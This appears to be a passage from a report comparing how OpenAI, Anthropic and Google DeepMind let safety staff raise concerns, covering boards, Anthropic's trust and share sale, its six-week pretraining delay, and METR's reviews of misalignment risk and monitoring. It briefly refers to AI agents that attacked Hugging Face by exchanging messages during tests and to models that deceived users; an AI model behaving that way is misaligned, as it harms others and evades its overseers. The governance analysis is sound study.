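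Stopping a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not yet released the models involved. The committee also oversees model development, and it could perhaps have required monitors on the tests if it had known about the agents' messages. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about them. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

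Safety staff have no published right to go to the committee directly. Under the 2024 rules, the committee hears about safety tests from the company's leadership, whose decisions it may have to overrule. The 2025 conditions give the nonprofit access to the company's employees, so Kolter could presumably ask one of Jain's specialists for an opinion. But he would need to know whom to ask and about what, so a specialist worried about something the committee has never heard of would need another way to raise it.

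California's law provides one, because Kolter should see the anonymous reports that go to the company's directors each quarter. These would help with a lasting problem, such as a test the company repeatedly fails to run, but they would be too slow for the agents' attack on Hugging Face, which took one weekend.

Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the nonprofit has staff to help with oversight, although it has hired people to give away its money. The committee's members are part-time directors who apparently have only the company's own employees to examine test results for them, whereas Lord Cherwell had Butt to go through the bombing photographs in 1941.

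In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano had joined its board and the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the foundation describes him as only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He therefore seems to be the second director who serves only the nonprofit. The agreements with the attorneys general required a second such director by late October.

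OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, he has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He can understand a technical report without an executive's help, which should make the leadership's briefings easier to challenge. He remains a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. The foundation says he will take no part in the Center's work on matters concerning OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations.

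### Findings outside the company

None of these arrangements gives a safety researcher the right to take a finding outside OpenAI. Brundage cited limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons for resigning in 2024. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Altman had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a member of the board, for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised the company.

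On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the complaint concerned how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* also reports their claim that other safety staff will now be afraid to raise concerns. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but in both, OpenAI's management decided what its analysts could tell an outside evaluator,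 much as the commander did at Coastal Command.

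## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: safety officers, councils and boards

Anthropic put one senior executive in charge of its safety rules and gave a trust run by outsiders the power to choose most of its directors. Google DeepMind has relied on councils of senior staff, and its chief executive reports to the chief executive of Alphabet.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The executive's title, Responsible Scaling Officer, comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023. In it, the company promised to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more capable of serious harm. In the version in force in May 2025, Anthropic committed to maintaining the post.

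Under that version, staff tested each new model against the policy's danger thresholds and sent a written report to the officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Those two decided whether training or release could proceed. If they approved a model that needed the stronger safeguards, they had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the trust before proceeding. The board and the trust could object beforehand, but the release did not need their consent. The officer also had to make sure the safety work had enough resources, check major contracts against the policy, and tell the board about serious breaches.

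Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024. In May of that year, TechCrunch had reported that Jan Leike, who had just left OpenAI, would lead a safety team at Anthropic and report to Kaplan. A researcher on Leike's team with bad news about a model was then two reporting steps from one of the two people who could hold the model back. But Kaplan was also one of the company's leading researchers, so he would have had to weigh a request for more tests against his own plans.

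OpenAI created the same difficulty when it put safety under Mia Glaese, and Kaplan's two jobs would not have fitted the arrangement in the EU's Code of Practice. As a co-founder, Kaplan had more standing than most safety officers, and Amodei could not easily have dismissed him for unwelcome advice. Basil Dickins, by contrast, was a career civil servant advising a Commander-in-Chief. Kaplan's standing protected him from his superior, but he still had his own interest in finishing a model.

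Staff could bypass their managers by anonymously reporting a suspected breach of the policy to the officer. Complaints about the officer were to go to one or more directors. Anthropic promised to protect people who used this process from retaliation. But the process covered only breaches of the policy, so a researcher who thought the company had followed its rules but set a threshold too high would have had to persuade Kaplan in the ordinary way.

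Anthropic has revised the policy several times since then, and version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026, so the officer's duties may have changed.

### What reaches the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust of that name, whose five trustees would have no financial interest in the company's success and would choose a growing share of its board. In a forum discussion of how much influence the trustees really have, Ewan Kingston quotes an announcement of 14 April 2026 that directors they had appointed now made up a majority of the board.

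The trustees choose new trustees themselves. In 2026, Anthropic announced that they had appointed Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic's chief executive therefore doesn't pick the people who oversee his board, whereas OpenAI's chief executive appointed the members of its Safety Advisory Group. However, the trustees are somewhat removed from the work. A former central banker is well qualified to ask whether a company is managing its risks, but would need help to judge whether a test of a model's hacking skill was hard enough.

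The trustees can get some of that help from outside. Since version 3.2 of the policy, dated 29 April, they have been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewer, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). Lord Cherwell did something similar in 1941 when he sent D. M. Butt to examine the bombing photographs. Such a review does part of an internal auditor's job, but only when the trustees ask for one. They are most likely to ask if they already suspect a problem, and much of what they know comes from the company.

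Under the first version of the policy, the board had to approve any change and consult the trustees beforehand, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove directors, which is slow. If they heard on a Monday that Anthropic planned to release a dangerous model that Friday, they could stop it only by persuading the directors they had elected, or by replacing them in time. OpenAI's board committee can halt a release directly. The threat of removal may still make Anthropic's directors take the trustees' views seriously well before any removal.

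### After the share sale

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, set out who would control the company afterwards. The Trust holds a special class of shares that elects a majority of the board. A company organised by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors.

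On a board of seven, for example, the Trust would choose at least four directors and the founders could choose the other three. Investors who bought shares in November could not outvote the founders even if they all agreed. This protects a cautious chief executive from shareholders who want faster releases, but it also means that only the directors chosen by the Trust could restrain an incautious one. Dario Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board.

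Employees other than the founders received shares that carry votes on a few matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, safety staff have a small part in deciding how much power the Trust keeps. But colleagues in research and sales outnumber them, and many employees have money in the company's shares.

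Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's directors have committed to a stricter rule, which bars them from considering shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety.

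Anthropic's sale of shares to the public gave its staff another way to raise a concern. American law requires the audit committee of a listed company to accept anonymous complaints from employees about accounting and auditing. A warning about a dangerous model would not normally qualify. But employees of listed companies are legally protected when they report that their employer has misled investors, and Anthropic now describes the dangers of its models to investors. A safety researcher who reports that such a description is false is therefore better protected than before the sale.

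### The six-week delay

On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve the security around the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

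An order to postpone a training run has to come from the top of the company. A security engineer can report that the weights are poorly protected, and an alignment researcher can report that the last model sometimes deceived its users, but neither can tell the research staff to postpone the run, the finance staff to accept the cost and the sales staff to wait for the new product. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so such a delay affects every department. Coastal Command's plan for flying and maintenance needed the authority of its Commander-in-Chief for the same reason.

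It is less clear who asked for the delay. Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard than the company then had, but he did not say there who had proposed it or whether the board had voted. Someone must have compared Anthropic's security and alignment with the new standard, and its safety and security staff were the obvious people to do it, but Amodei could have chosen the standard himself. The directors very probably knew about the delay, since the company was selling its shares at about the same time, but it is unknown whether they pressed for it, approved it or simply heard about it.

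The delay also served a policy that Amodei was already promoting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation to require risk assessments, audits and embedded outside evaluators, and to limit how fast companies could develop the most advanced AI. He presented Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards such rules. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's chief executive can slow a training run, but weak evidence that safety staff could make him do so against his will. Bomber Command's scientists had a similar success with target marking, which suited their commander.

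A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the share filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. The company's published plans were a poor guide to what it would do, perhaps because its decisions depended so much on what Amodei and a few others thought at the time.

Some readers doubted that the delay set Anthropic back much. In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, one asked whether the company had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover, someone inside would probably expose it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because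 the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two estimates measure different things, since a company can lose much of its lead without greatly affecting when the industry as a whole reaches a dangerous capability.

Amodei announced two further measures. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. The delay could help safety staff more than its length suggests, because they could examine a model before their colleagues come to depend on it.

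### METR's reviews

Anthropic also shares its judgements about its own models with outsiders. METR, the nonprofit evaluator at the centre of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals, has reviewed several of the company's risk reports. The August 2026 report covers models up to 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the report, gives its length as 186 pages.

One part of it concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning the danger that a model with goals its developers did not intend could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from very low to low. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) give the main steps of the argument:

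- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can use covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about will probably do little harm.
- Severe misalignment that it does not know about is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour everywhere, and the expected harm from misalignment limited to particular situations is low.
- Monitoring, security and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of what remains.

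On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the first step in the argument, the models' limited capabilities. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. Their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because each new model is likely to be more capable, and the argument will then have to rely more on the other steps.

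They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that such methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report alone would have overestimated the monitoring. Harold Larnder's rules for reports leaving Coastal Command had a similar effect.

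Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could test the company's reasoning but had little chance of finding a problem that its staff had missed, whereas Butt had been able to examine the photographs himself.

Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. This is to Anthropic's credit, though a harsher review might have tested its restraint more.

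On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, on different terms from those of the October review. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, and wrote that they should neither hold shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially. Under the new arrangement, METR decides its own conclusions. Anthropic can still remove non-public information, but METR may tell readers that Anthropic has done so and whether the missing material mattered, whereas at Coastal Command outsiders were not supposed to notice that anything was missing.

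The first results show that Anthropic can still redact important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, and METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But outsiders cannot check how well the evidence supports those conclusions, and METR acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

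The same work led METR to disagree with part of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Both reviews came out on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

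The timing suggests that METR may have influenced that decision, but the company's explanation does not depend on METR's finding. An earlier METR criticism had less visible effect. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR can publish such a judgement but can't order more tests or a delay, so it still has to persuade Amodei, the board or the Trust.

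### Google DeepMind's councils

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in 2023. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, runs the combined organisation. He reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

In August 2024 Rohin Shah and colleagues described their team at Google DeepMind, AGI Safety and Alignment, in a post on the Alignment Forum. The team studied the largest risks from advanced AI and tested models for dangerous capabilities. It was part of a wider safety organisation, led by Anca Dragan, that also trained the then-current Gemini models to behave safely. Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, was the team's executive sponsor. This gave its researchers a senior ally besides their own managers, although a sponsor may not have the authority to make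 others act on a team's findings.

Two councils linked this work to the leadership. In an April 2025 post on its approach to AGI, Google DeepMind described an AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, that recommended safety measures. This council worked with a Responsibility and Safety Council co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who oversaw the company's work on responsibility.

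The company's Frontier Safety Framework gave the councils a part in decisions about particular models. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could help cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. One level might concern help with a cyberattack. Staff test models for early signs of these abilities, using an alert threshold that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. The February 2025 version required a response plan for any model that reached the threshold, and a suitable governance body had to review and approve the plan. The framework gave the two DeepMind councils and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of such bodies.

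In the September 2025 version, the company said it would review a safety case, a written argument that the protections have made the risk acceptable, before releasing a model that had reached one of these levels. It extended these reviews to large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research, because a model can do harm before any customer has it.

The councils had more authority than an advisory group, because a release was supposed to wait for their approval. But Legg and Ibrahim were senior managers at the company whose models they reviewed. If Hassabis had wanted to release a model that one of his councils considered unsafe, its members would have had to resist their chief executive or take the matter to Google. The third council could be more useful here, because it belonged to Google as a whole.

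Pichai had already transferred Google's Responsible AI teams from its research division to DeepMind in April 2024, to bring them closer to where the company built its models. Mark Chen later made a similar argument for moving safety staff at OpenAI. Pichai moved other safety teams to Google's central trust and safety organisation, outside the laboratory. This division makes sense if the people near the models build safeguards and the people outside judge them, but Google DeepMind's own researchers also ran the tests for dangerous capabilities.

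### When the laboratory's chief has a superior

In October 2024 Google moved the team behind the Gemini app into Hassabis's organisation, which made him responsible for a major product as well as the research. If a safety researcher persuades him that a new Gemini model is dangerous, he can change its training, add safeguards or recommend against releasing it.

Hassabis has less authority elsewhere in Google. Suppose the researcher finds that a model already used in Google's search engine and office software gives dangerous help to criminals. Other executives run those products, so if they refuse to withdraw the model, Hassabis would need Pichai to order them to. He would also need Alphabet's money for a large increase in the computing power for safety tests. Sir Philip Joubert was in a similar position at Coastal Command when he needed the explosive Torpex.

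A safety team has one advantage when the lab's chief reports to someone who works full-time in the same company, because that person can overrule him. At Anthropic, a researcher who fails to persuade Amodei can appeal only to the board and the Trust, which meet from time to time. At Google, Pichai could overrule Hassabis the same day. But Pichai would usually hear about the problem from Hassabis, whose own decision would be in dispute, and Pichai is also responsible for the search and cloud businesses that want the model.

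The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for more independence, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google turned them down. Such a structure might have let DeepMind refuse an order from Google to release a model. But DeepMind's safety staff would still have answered to Hassabis, so they might have gained little in a dispute with him.

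Outsiders have examined some of the laboratory's internal risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risk that AI agents that companies use internally might act against their developers' intentions. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part.

Pichai reports to Alphabet's board, but the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the shareholders' votes. Brin has returned to work on Gemini, and in February 2025 The New York Times reported on a memo in which he urged its staff to work longer hours and complained that Google "can't keep building nanny products" full of filters. If a safety researcher's warning went all the way up, one of Alphabet's two most powerful shareholders would be among those pressing for faster progress.

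In 2024 the investment firm Trillium proposed adding AI oversight to the written duties of the board's audit committee. The board opposed the proposal, and shareholders voted it down.
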